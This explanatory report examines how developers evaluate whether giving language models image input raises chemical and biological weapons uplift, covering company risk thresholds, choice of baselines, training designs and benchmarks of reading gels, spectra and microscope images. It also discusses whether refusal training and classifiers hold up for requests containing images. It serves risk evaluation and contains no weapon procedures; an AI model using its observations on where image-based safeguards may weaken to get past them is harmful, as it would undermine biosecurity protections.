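# Does image understanding change a language model's chemical and biological risk? How multimodal uplift is evaluated

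## What uplift means and what changes when a model can see

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A vision-language model also accepts images, so a user can attach a photograph, a chart or a scanned page to a question and get an answer in text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video, and can produce text, audio and images. (A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests.) Reading images is a separate ability from producing them, and it is the one that could matter to someone who wants help with an experiment.

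Before releasing a leading model, developers test whether it could help a person make a chemical or biological weapon. A developer that adds image input to a text-only model has to ask whether the answer changes. Meta concluded in 2024 that image understanding was unlikely to have increased the scientific capabilities of its Llama 3.2 models. How reliable such a conclusion is depends on what the developer measured and what it compared the new model with.

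### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what the model itself can do on a test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI gave it four sets of questions about laboratory work and why experiments fail, each with a threshold the company had set from human experts' scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers.

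Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the best alternative they would otherwise have. A model that can answer every question in a textbook gives little uplift to a student who owns the book and has time to read it. A model's high test score can also overstate how much it would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may carry out good advice poorly in the lab.

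A test score is therefore evidence about uplift but not a measurement of it, and OpenAI treats its own scores that way. It decided to handle GPT-6 Astra as a model that could help a novice make a weapon, but called the decision precautionary and said laboratory studies with people might change it. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's system card for an earlier product, reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the extra safeguards anyway.

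Risk is the chance that serious harm follows once a model is in use, together with how bad that harm would be. It depends on the model's capability, the number of people who want to do harm, their access to the model and the safeguards around it. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) released in June, have the same underlying capability but differ in risk because their access and safeguards differ. Both have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 is open to the public and comes with classifiers, separate programs that detect requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and block them or hand them to an older model. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

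Outside testers also separate the two. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in several safeguard configurations. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives mixed capability results, with no distinct step up from earlier models. The finding SecureBio considered most consequential was about refusals, which capability scores don't measure. With the outer layer of classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused a set of requests that OpenAI's previous checkpoints had tended to refuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and the variants with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

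Uplift is a difference, so it can only be measured against a specified alternative. For a person with a scientific question, the alternative might be an internet search, a library, a knowledgeable colleague or last year's model. The same model can give large uplift over a search engine and almost none over its predecessor. When people disagree about whether a new feature "matters", they are often making different comparisons.

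### The thresholds that developers use

Companies turn these ideas into thresholds, levels of capability at which they plan stronger protections. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. The current wording of both is in version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

CB-1 covers known kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

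CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programmes. With a CB-2 model, the team would no longer have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (the policy suggests hundreds) to get from design to deployment. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that an earlier version of the policy referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, though replacing a specialist sounds harder than assisting a team.

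OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of biological and chemical capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means uplift compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recognises. It is also Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. If a model is Critical, OpenAI commits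 to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, since both concern beginners and known weapons. CB-2 and Critical match less well, because Anthropic pictures a funded team that lacks a top specialist, while OpenAI pictures an expert, or no person at all. The baselines also differ. Anthropic's footnote to CB-2 gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023, when capable chatbots were already common, while OpenAI's reference point is 2021. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests and uses them to represent the whole chemical and biological category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. Its tests could therefore miss an improvement that appeared only in chemistry.

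OpenAI's wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted its biological tests under High and Critical, and OpenAI placed both of its new models at High (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold. It judged that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Both companies therefore place their best current models at or above the lower level of their scales.

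### Three questions inside one

None of the four definitions mentions images or sets different levels for different kinds of input. A developer that adds image input therefore has to ask three questions to work out whether the addition moves the model toward one of those levels.

The first question is whether the model has become better at chemistry and biology in plain text. Adding vision usually involves further training, which can improve or worsen its answers to text-only questions. The second is whether the model can now do tasks that need a picture, such as reading a value off a graph when the accompanying text doesn't report it. The third is whether the safeguards still work when a request contains an image. Developers build refusal training and classifiers largely from examples, and if most of those examples are text, the protection may not carry over to images.

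The question about safeguards needs its own tests. OpenAI uses a set of forbidden requests that combine text and images, which it introduced with ChatGPT agent, and measures how often the model responds safely. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra generally did better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The one decline, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. These results don't show whether the model can read a scientific image. But a model becomes riskier if images weaken its refusals, even if vision adds nothing to its scientific ability.

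The other two questions are about capability, and a simple identity connects them. Give the old model and the new one the same questions, each of which comes with a picture. Then:

**new model with image − old model in text = change in text ability + gain from the image**

The change in text ability is the new model's text-only score minus the old model's text-only score. The gain from the image is the new model's score with the image minus its text-only score. The new model's text-only score cancels when the two are added, so the identity holds for any scores.

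The scores below are invented. They suppose a test of 100 questions.

| Condition (invented scores) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Old model, text only | 40 |
| New model, text only | 43 |
| New model, text and image | 52 |
| Old model, text and a written description of the image | 48 |

The new model with the image scores 12 points higher than the old model with text alone. Of these points, 3 come from the change in text ability (43 − 40) and 9 from adding the image (52 − 43). If a developer published only the 12-point total, readers could not tell whether the gain came from vision or from the new model being better at biology. A small total can also hide a loss in text ability and a larger gain from images.

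Refusals can distort the scores being subtracted. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a test of practical know-how that people rarely write down, but 90% when every refusal and partial answer was counted as a success. The company attributed some large jumps in its results mostly to safety training, which had made the model refuse more often, rather than to any change in what the model could do. If the old and new models refuse at different rates, or if the new one refuses more often when given a picture, the difference in scores reflects refusals as well as knowledge. Testing a helpful-only model, which the developer trains without refusals, removes most of this problem.

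It can also be unclear which model counts as the old one. A developer that adds vision to a finished text model can use that text model as the baseline. GPT-4o has no such predecessor, because OpenAI says it trained a single neural network on text, vision and audio together. The nearest text-only comparison is a model from an earlier generation, so the measured change in text ability includes the effects of every other difference between the two, from training data to network size. Testers can still measure the gain from an image by running the new model with and without it.

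### Choosing the baseline

In the first three rows of the table, the person using the old model has no way to convey the picture to it. Real users can describe the image in words, or run it through a separate image reader, such as software that extracts printed text or another company's vision-language model, and paste the output into the text-only model. In the fourth row, the old model gets a description and scores 48, which reduces the new model's advantage from 12 points to 4. The 4-point figure is more relevant to a claim about uplift, because uplift means improvement over the best alternative, and a determined person can usually do better than a text model with the picture missing.

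How well a written description replaces an image depends on who writes it. An experienced scientist knows which feature matters and can name it. A novice may describe everything except the detail that explains the failure, and a model that reads the image directly then supplies something the novice could not have put into words. Vision is therefore probably most valuable to the people covered by CB-1 and High, and less valuable to the experts and well-staffed teams covered by CB-2 and Critical. A developer that writes its test descriptions with specialists' help will tend to understate how much vision helps a beginner. A separate image reader narrows the gap for novices if it picks out the right details without being told what to look for.

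A developer must also decide how far back to place the baseline. The advantage of OpenAI's reference to 2021 is that it captures the cumulative effect of small increases. If a company compares each release only with the one before, a long series of slightly more useful models can pass, even as their total uplift over a world without such models grows large. The argument for a moving baseline is that once a rival's model with the same ability is freely available, withholding one's own prevents little. Similarly, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though only after confirming that the risk landscape has changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. The danger is that every company reasons in the same way. Anthropic similarly warns that if some companies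 pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

To evaluate image input, a developer needs both a fixed baseline, such as 2021, and a text-only baseline. The fixed baseline can't isolate the effect of vision because the comparison also includes years of progress in text. The text-only baseline isolates that effect but doesn't show how close the model already was to a threshold. A 4-point gain may be harmless in a model far below the High threshold but enough to move a model just below it across. If the model had already crossed the threshold before it gained vision, the developer should already have safeguards, and the most urgent check is whether they still work when a request includes an image.

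## How image input is added and whether it changes what the model knows in text

Whether a developer has a text-only baseline depends on how it added vision. Some developers attach new parts to a finished language model without changing the model's own weights. Others continue training the finished model on images and text together, or train a new model on both from the start. Only the first method guarantees that the model's answers to plain text stay the same.

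### How an image reaches the language model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights determine how the layers transform the vectors.

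An image is a grid of pixels, which must be converted into vectors before a language model can use it. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, does this. A vision encoder, a separate network already trained to match pictures with captions, divides the image into small patches and produces vectors for them. A small network called a merger converts these vectors into the form that the language model takes as input. The system then places them in the model's context, next to the vectors for the words of the question, as if they were ordinary tokens. Unlike a written transcript from an external image reader, the patch vectors need not correspond to any words.

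### An adapter on a frozen language model

An adapter is a set of extra layers that feed the encoder's output into an existing language model. The developer freezes the language model, so its weights don't change during training. Meta used this design for the vision models in Llama 3.2, as the guide *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains.

In this design, the patch vectors stay separate from the sequence of word vectors. The adapter's layers sit between the frozen layers and use cross-attention, in which each word's vector draws on the patch vectors most relevant to it. The adapter adds the result to the word's vector before the next frozen layer processes it. The developer trains the adapter, and usually the encoder too, on pictures paired with text.

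Let *h* be the vectors for the words, *v* the vectors for the image, *f* a frozen layer and *g* the adapter layer before it. In simplified form, the computation is:

- **with an image:** *f*(*h* + *g*(*h*, *v*))
- **without an image:** *f*(*h*)

The second line is exactly what the old model computed. Without an image there is no *v*, so the software skips *g*, and *f* has the same weights as before. The same is true of every layer, so the new model gives the same next-token probabilities as the old one. DeepLearning.AI's *Llama Herd Expands* describes Llama 3.2 as responding to text identically to Llama 3.1.

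If the language weights stay frozen when image input is added, the model's text ability doesn't change, so the text-only baseline is as good as it can be. The developer only has to confirm that the weights are identical, including after the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Replies to the same prompt can still differ if the system picks tokens at random or adds different hidden instructions.

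This guarantee doesn't limit what the model can do with a picture. In the first line, *g*, whose weights are all new, changes the input to *f*, so the frozen layers may give answers they would not have given to the question alone. The encoder and the adapter can also store knowledge. If their training data include captioned scientific figures, they may learn to link an appearance to a name, even though the language weights haven't changed. Even an irrelevant photograph passes through *g*, so the guarantee doesn't cover a text question with a picture attached. With an adapter, the change in text ability in the previous section's identity is zero, but the gain from the image is not fixed.

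### Further training of an existing model

Alibaba built Qwen3-VL by continuing to train its Qwen3 language models. Qwen3-VL converts pixels to vectors in much the same way as Qwen2.5-VL. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the merger combines each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one visual token. The system also adds outputs from three levels of the encoder inside the first three layers of the language model, which preserves more visual detail.

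Alibaba first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, keeping the language model and the encoder frozen. As with an adapter, this left the model's answers to plain text unchanged. The next three stages could change those answers, because Alibaba trained all the parts together, on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens in total. It mixed plain text with the images and video to protect the model's language skills.

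When vision training changes the language weights, the developer has to test the model before and after that training to find out how its text answers differ. The cause of any difference may also be hard to identify. Alibaba's new data included more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises and 6 million captions for scientific and technical diagrams, and a model can learn science from the wording of an exercise without using its picture.

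### Native multimodal training

In native multimodal training, one model learns from text and images from the start. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a design with no separate encoder. A single layer turns each image patch directly into a vector, which is placed among the word vectors. All the weights are trained together. Training scores only the model's text predictions, so the images serve as context for the words around them.

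As with GPT-4o, there is no text-only predecessor. To measure the change in text ability, the developer would have to train a second model without images, which would be expensive for a leading model.

A model described as natively multimodal can still have a text-only baseline. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, calls the model native. But Moonshot built it by taking Kimi K2, a text model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. Kimi K2 can serve as the baseline, but any difference between the two models reflects the extra training as well as the addition of image input.

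### The image-and-padding experiment

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent trained pairs of small native models to find out what the pictures themselves contribute. The models came in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for any one token, which are only some of its total). One model in each pair trained on images and text. For the other, the researchers replaced every image patch vector with the same blank padding vector, so it received the captions without the pictures. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the data and the training settings. Each model processed about 325 billion tokens, 250 billion from plain text and 75 billion from captioned images and illustrated documents.

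The main measure was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. The researchers calculated the relative gap between the twins:

**gap = (loss with padding − loss with images) ÷ loss with images**

The pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted plain text. A positive gap means the pictures helped, and the gap averaged −0.006%, ranging from −0.095% to +0.128% across model sizes and amounts of compute.

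On text that accompanied images, the gap between the image model and the padding model rose from 3.35% at the smallest computing budget to 8.09% at the largest. The fitted trend implies that the gap grows about 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in computing. This is partly expected because only the image model could use the picture when predicting its caption, so the result concerns the use of images more than knowledge available in text. It still suggests that a finding of no effect from vision in a small model may not hold for a larger one.

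The researchers also gave both twins 15 text-only tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. At 3 billion parameters, the image model averaged 46.33% and the padding model 45.75%. Across the six sizes, the difference in average score ranged from about −0.4 to +0.8 points. Scores on individual tests differed by more, in both directions. The largest image model scored 4.3 points higher than its twin on a test of social common sense and 4.2 points lower on a set of hard reasoning problems. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

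Spatial reasoning was the exception. On 15 further text-only tests about layouts, routes and arrangements of objects, the largest image model averaged 44.25% and its twin 39.87%. The image model was ahead at five of the six sizes. During the training of the largest pair, the image model led most consistently in locating objects (by 2.9 points on average), navigation (3.0) and planning how to stack blocks (5.2). On spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge, the two models' averages differed by no more than 0.6 points. Training on images can therefore improve some of a model's skills on text-only tasks, even when its overall text loss doesn't change.

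### Separating the captions from the pictures

The padding model learned from the captions, so it is not a true text-only model. An earlier study by the same group includes one. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same amount of plain text and added between zero and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. The table combines the two studies' results for models with 3 billion active parameters. The averages cover the 15 general tests that both studies used, including MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

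| Training data | Average of 15 text tests | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 45.36 | 24.88 |
| Plain text, plus captions with blank padding | 45.75 | 25.49 |
| Plain text, plus captions with images | 46.33 | 27.68 |

Adding the captions raised the average by only about 0.4 points, and adding the pictures raised it by only about 0.6. The MMLU-Pro results are less reassuring, since the pictures account for 2.2 points of a 2.8-point rise, and the image model beat its twin there in 12 of the 13 tests the researchers ran during training. But the padding model did better at 590 million parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model that received only 50 billion multimodal tokens scored 23.93, below the text-only model. The evidence is too noisy to show that pictures improve exam knowledge, but the small change in the average doesn't rule it out.

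Both studies held the amount of plain text fixed, so the models with images received more training in total. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing, training on images leaves less for text. Wu and colleagues estimated that a model with the highest share of images would need about 17% more computing to predict text as well as a text-only model. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also found that adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely changed how well models predicted text. Their predictions improved slightly on one collection of text and worsened slightly on another.

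### How far the result carries

The models in these experiments know very little science by current standards. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten answer choices, so guessing gets about 10% right. The best model in the table got 28%, while the largest version of Qwen3-VL got 81.8%. Results from such weak models can't show whether images would add to the knowledge of a model that already answers most questions correctly. The researchers also tested the models right after basic training, before the stages that turn a model into an assistant.

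Neither study tested knowledge relevant to chemical or biological weapons, and the overall text loss is a poor substitute for such a test. If virology accounted for a thousandth of the total loss on a text collection, and vision training reduced the loss on virology by 5%, the total would fall by only 0.005%, far less than the ordinary spread between the twins.

The most important limit is that both twins were trained on the captions. This was the right design for isolating the effect of the pictures, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what it learned from the accompanying text, since that knowledge poses the same risk. When real vision training includes millions of science exercises, the new model may know more science because of their text. This experiment would not measure that gain as an effect of vision, because both twins would have been trained on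 the same text.

The kind of picture probably matters too. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used pages from scientific documents instead of general web images. It continued training existing models either on text that software had extracted from the pages or on images of the same pages. Both versions then received identical fine-tuning and took text-only tests.

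Training on page images produced higher scores than training on extracted text for all four models tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 77.84% without the extra documents, 76.24% after training on the extracted text and 79.29% after training on the images. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the scores were 39.71%, 43.88% and 47.10%. The researchers attribute the difference to information in figures, equations and page layout that text extraction loses. Consistent with this, the advantage was largest on material with a lot of visual structure and disappeared on material that was mostly text.

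This is the strongest evidence against applying the padding result to scientific images, but it has limits. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a three-point lead is about six questions. The training method was also unusual, because the model had to predict the next patch of a page, whereas Wu and colleagues scored only predictions of text. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that training on pictures of scientific pages can improve scientific answers in text, but not that ordinary vision training does so.

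### Text scores of released models

Released models are far larger than the experimental ones, and some have a text-only relative. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* compares the largest Qwen3-VL model with a text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. These are some of the scores for the versions that answer without a long reasoning phase:

| Text-only test | Qwen3 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 77.5 | 74.3 |
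| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many fields) | 62.6 | 60.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.8 | 54.3 |

The vision-language model did slightly worse than its text-only counterpart on tests of knowledge and better on mathematics and programming. It was ahead on 5 of the 17 tests in this comparison, although the report generally describes it as beating the text-only model on most language tests. For a developer worried about biology and chemistry, the drop of about three points on graduate-level science is more informative than any overall average.

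However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision, because the text-only model is an updated release with its own fine-tuning and may not be the exact model to which Alibaba added the encoder. The choice of text-only release can change the result a great deal. Two smaller Qwen3-VL models beat the original Qwen3 models of the same sizes on every text test in the report. Only one of the two had an updated text-only counterpart, and its results were only comparable to that model's or somewhat better. Much of the apparent gain over the original models therefore probably came from better training in general.

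*Kimi K2.5* reports trial runs in which Moonshot kept the total amounts of text and visual data fixed but varied when it added the images. A model trained with a small share of images throughout scored 45.5 on text knowledge. One trained only on text for the first 80% of training, and then on equal parts text and images, scored 43.1. Two developers could therefore use the same data but report different effects on text if they added the images at different times.

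Moonshot also saw text scores rise after training the model on images late in development. This was a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on tasks that required looking at a picture, including scientific problems. The model's text-only score rose from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA Diamond and from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the pictures, since similar reinforcement learning on text might also have raised the scores. But because text ability can change after the basic training, a developer can't rely on a single measurement taken at that point.

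### When vision training costs text skills

Some models lose text ability when they are trained on images, because this training adjusts weights that may have supported older skills. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports that Alibaba's vision-capable search models score slightly lower on text tasks than text-only models of similar size. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) studied small models trained on little data and found that the text-only model generally matched or beat the multimodal one on language tests. Averaging the two models' weights helped preserve the language skills.

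The loss can be larger in a specialised area. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that models trained to answer questions about images in Basque performed worse on text-only Basque tasks than the language models they were built on. Making 17% of the training examples text-only recovered part of the loss, but a considerable gap remained.

A test in English would have missed that decline. General tests can likewise miss a gain or loss of knowledge in virology or organic chemistry. A developer that has changed the language weights therefore needs to repeat its text-only chemical and biological tests, even if the model's general scores are almost the same.

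## What pictures contribute to chemical and biological work

A developer that has compared the text answers of its new and old models still has to find out how much the new model gains from seeing a picture. That depends partly on the picture. Some scientific images contain information that anyone could type out for a text-only model, while others show things that even a specialist would struggle to describe.

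### What each kind of image carries

A drawing of a molecule is the clearest case of an image with a written equivalent. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of letters and symbols, using notations such as SMILES. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen atoms left implicit. Extra symbols record how the atoms are arranged in space. A person who knows a compound's name can usually find its SMILES line in a public database and paste it into a text-only model.

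A spectrum is a graph of how a sample responds to radiation or, in mass spectrometry, of the masses of its fragments. Its main information is in its peaks, which the instrument can usually export as a list of numbers. The list leaves out some clues, such as a sloping background that may indicate a problem with the measurement. Text can replace a table without losing information. It can also replace a plot if the data behind it were published, but otherwise a reader has to estimate the values from the axes.

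A gel separates proteins or pieces of DNA into bands by size. A trained person can write down where the bands are and roughly how strong they look. Microscope images and photographs of culture dishes have no standard notation. A biologist can describe the features that seem to matter, but that description is an interpretation, and it omits whatever the biologist didn't notice. A photograph of equipment contains mostly irrelevant detail, but it may also show why an experiment isn't working, such as a loose clamp.

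| Image | Can text carry the content? | What a beginner may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Structure drawing | Yes, in a notation such as SMILES | The marks for arrangement in space |
| Table in a paper | Yes | Very little |
| Plot in a paper | Yes, if the numbers are available | The type of scale, the error bars |
| Spectrum | Mostly, as a list of peaks | Which peaks are unexpected |
| Gel | Partly, as band positions and strengths | Faint or extra bands |
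| Microscope or culture image | Only as an expert's interpretation | The feature that matters, and its name |
| Photograph of equipment | Only if the writer spots the relevant detail | The fault, if it looks normal |

Image input should therefore add least for structure drawings and tables, and most for specimens and equipment. But it adds nothing unless the model can read the image correctly.

### Molecules, spectra and published figures

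*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MaCBench, which tests models on extracting data from papers, understanding experiments and interpreting results. The team made most of the images themselves by photographing laboratory set-ups or plotting experimental data. The four models they tested are now old, so the scores are useful mainly for showing the pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

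On average, the models matched a hand-drawn molecule to the right SMILES string 80% of the time, about four times the rate for guessing. They did far worse when the answer depended on arrangement in space. They correctly identified how two isomers (molecules with the same atoms arranged differently) were related 24% of the time, about 10 points above guessing. Their accuracy on spectra and similar graphs also varied by task. In X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal the structure of crystals, they found the tallest peak 74% of the time but ranked the peaks correctly only 28% of the time.

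Alampara and colleagues also gave the models some of the same content as text, and the models did better with the text on every task compared. The next section discusses this kind of controlled comparison. In 2024, a user who could type out the content of these images had good reason to do so. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, the larger of Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models, did little better than guessing on data extraction.

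Models have since become much better at reading published figures. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from 2024, includes multiple-choice questions about figures from research papers. According to *Section 6* (2026), a web summary of the capability results in an Anthropic system card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.5% on these questions and Claude Mythos Preview scored 79.7%, compared with 77.0% for human experts. With software tools, the models scored 75.1% and 89.0%.

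*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor to that test, has 101 new questions about figures and 100 about tables, and replaces multiple-choice answers with free responses. Each question comes in three versions. In the first, the model receives the figure or table as an image. In the second, it receives the whole paper and must locate the right figure or table, and in the third it must find the paper as well. The leading models did well when given the image, worse when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper.

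Finding the right figure is therefore a bigger obstacle now than reading it. Someone who already has the paper could still benefit from image input when a value appears only in a graph. The LABBench2 questions are poor evidence of how often that happens, because Laurent and colleagues told the question writers to choose facts that appear nowhere in the paper outside the figure. Authors usually describe their main results in the text too, where a text-only model can read them.

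### Gels, cells and other raw results

A published figure is tidier than most of what scientists see in the laboratory, because its authors have chosen a clear example and labelled it. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about the messier images that biotechnology companies work with, including gels, cell images, molecular structures and diagrams of evolutionary trees. Professional scientists wrote each question, and at least one other expert answered it independently. The researchers kept a question only if the experts agreed on the answer.

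The best two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered just 26.5% of the questions correctly from the image alone. The highest score by any model was 43.5% on evolutionary trees, 31.7% on molecular structures, 30.4% on gels and similar blots, and 21.7% on counting cells or estimating their quantity. Claude Fable 5 has no score because its safeguards blocked most of the requests, which also means that a member of the public using it would have got little help with these images.

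The VIALS results differ strikingly from those of LAB-Bench, though the two tested different models and LAB-Bench is multiple choice. Depending on the model, between 83% and 93% of the errors in VIALS were misreadings: a wrong count, a value from the wrong lane, an overlooked feature or a misunderstood diagram. Misapplied scientific principles accounted for only 2% to 6%. The models apparently had much of the relevant knowledge but couldn't read the facts from the pictures. If so, better perception alone could raise their scores a great deal.

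Giving the models software tools had much the same effect. When Lau and colleagues let them write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8% and Kimi K3's from 20.9% to 64.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved to 49.1% with the better of two set-ups, while one weaker model got slightly worse. The models used between 10 and 432 times as many tokens as they did without tools, which matters to a company that processes thousands of images but probably not to a person trying to interpret one gel. A developer that tests image reading without tools could therefore report a score less than half as high as its users can obtain.

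Tools also complicate the choice of baseline. A text-only model that can run code could write a program to measure the bands in an image file without seeing the image. Lau and colleagues didn't test this, so some of the improvement they found may not depend on vision.

### Microscope images

In microscopy, it is harder to say how much models have improved. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,042 questions about what a microscope image shows, what might explain it and which experiment to do next. Twelve biologists wrote the questions, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each, and the researchers then converted them to multiple choice. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 52.8%, compared with 22% for guessing. The two Llama 3.2 vision models scored 42.4% and 30.3%.

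Three specialists reviewed 30 of one model's mistakes on MicroVQA and attributed half to misperceiving the image and 30% to gaps in knowledge. Mistakes on VIALS were split less evenly between causes, perhaps because MicroVQA's questions require more interpretation.

Newer models score higher on MicroVQA, but not necessarily because they interpret images better. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 61.5%. On the 240 questions that none of the paper's three test models had answered correctly without the image, those scores fell to 23.2% and 15.4%. This filter removes questions that a model got right by luck or from general knowledge, so the remaining questions are unusually hard. Even so, scores that close to guessing suggest that these models often got little information from the microscope images.

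One cause may be that the vision encoder was trained on few microscope images. *MicroCLIP* (2026) compared encoders on 160 cell images, each showing one of five structures inside the cell. Five general-purpose encoders identified the structure in 12.5% to 41.9% of images, compared with 20% for guessing. An encoder trained on microscope images reached 88.1%.

That comparison tested only the encoders, on a task well suited to the specialised one, and a complete vision-language model might make better use of a general encoder's output. But the comparison shows how much the training images can matter. If two developers each add image understanding to a model, it may be that only the model trained on microscopy images can tell one part of a cell from another.

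### Counting coffee mugs

Some of the difficulty models have with pictures is unrelated to science. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

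Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. This doesn't mean that the models misread most pictures, because the figure excludes questions they answered correctly. It also partly reflects known weaknesses, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. A more telling result is that extra time for reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, since a model that has miscounted the objects in a picture can spend that time reasoning from the wrong number.

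None of these pictures came from a laboratory, but the same kind of mistake was the most common in VIALS, where errors in counting or measuring made up between 28% and 42% of each model's failures. The models were also inconsistent, each answering fewer than 17% of the questions correctly on all three attempts. A scientist who knows roughly what to expect will catch many such errors, but a beginner may act on the first answer.

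### Do beginners gain the most?

Image input probably helps beginners more than experts, because a beginner may not know which details to describe. Suppose a microbiologist and a beginner are each growing baker's yeast on a dish, and a second kind of colony appears on both. The microbiologist will write that the dish is contaminated, and a text-only model can advise from there. The beginner, who has never seen a pure culture, may write only that the dish has pale spots on it. If the beginner sends a photograph instead, the model can detect the second kind of colony.

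A trained scientist can also be a beginner with an unfamiliar kind of image, and may not know what to describe. Burgess and colleagues also gave their questions to biologists, who scored only 50.3% because expertise in one area of microscopy carried over poorly to others.

The argument requires the model to get more information from the picture than the beginner does, and there is some evidence that it can. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 756 questions based on real laboratory records in organic synthesis and materials science. Each combines images, such as a photograph of a sample or a spectrum, with a short account of the experiment. The model must explain in its own words what is happening or what to do next. Two AI models score the answer from 0 to 3 against criteria that experts wrote for that question.

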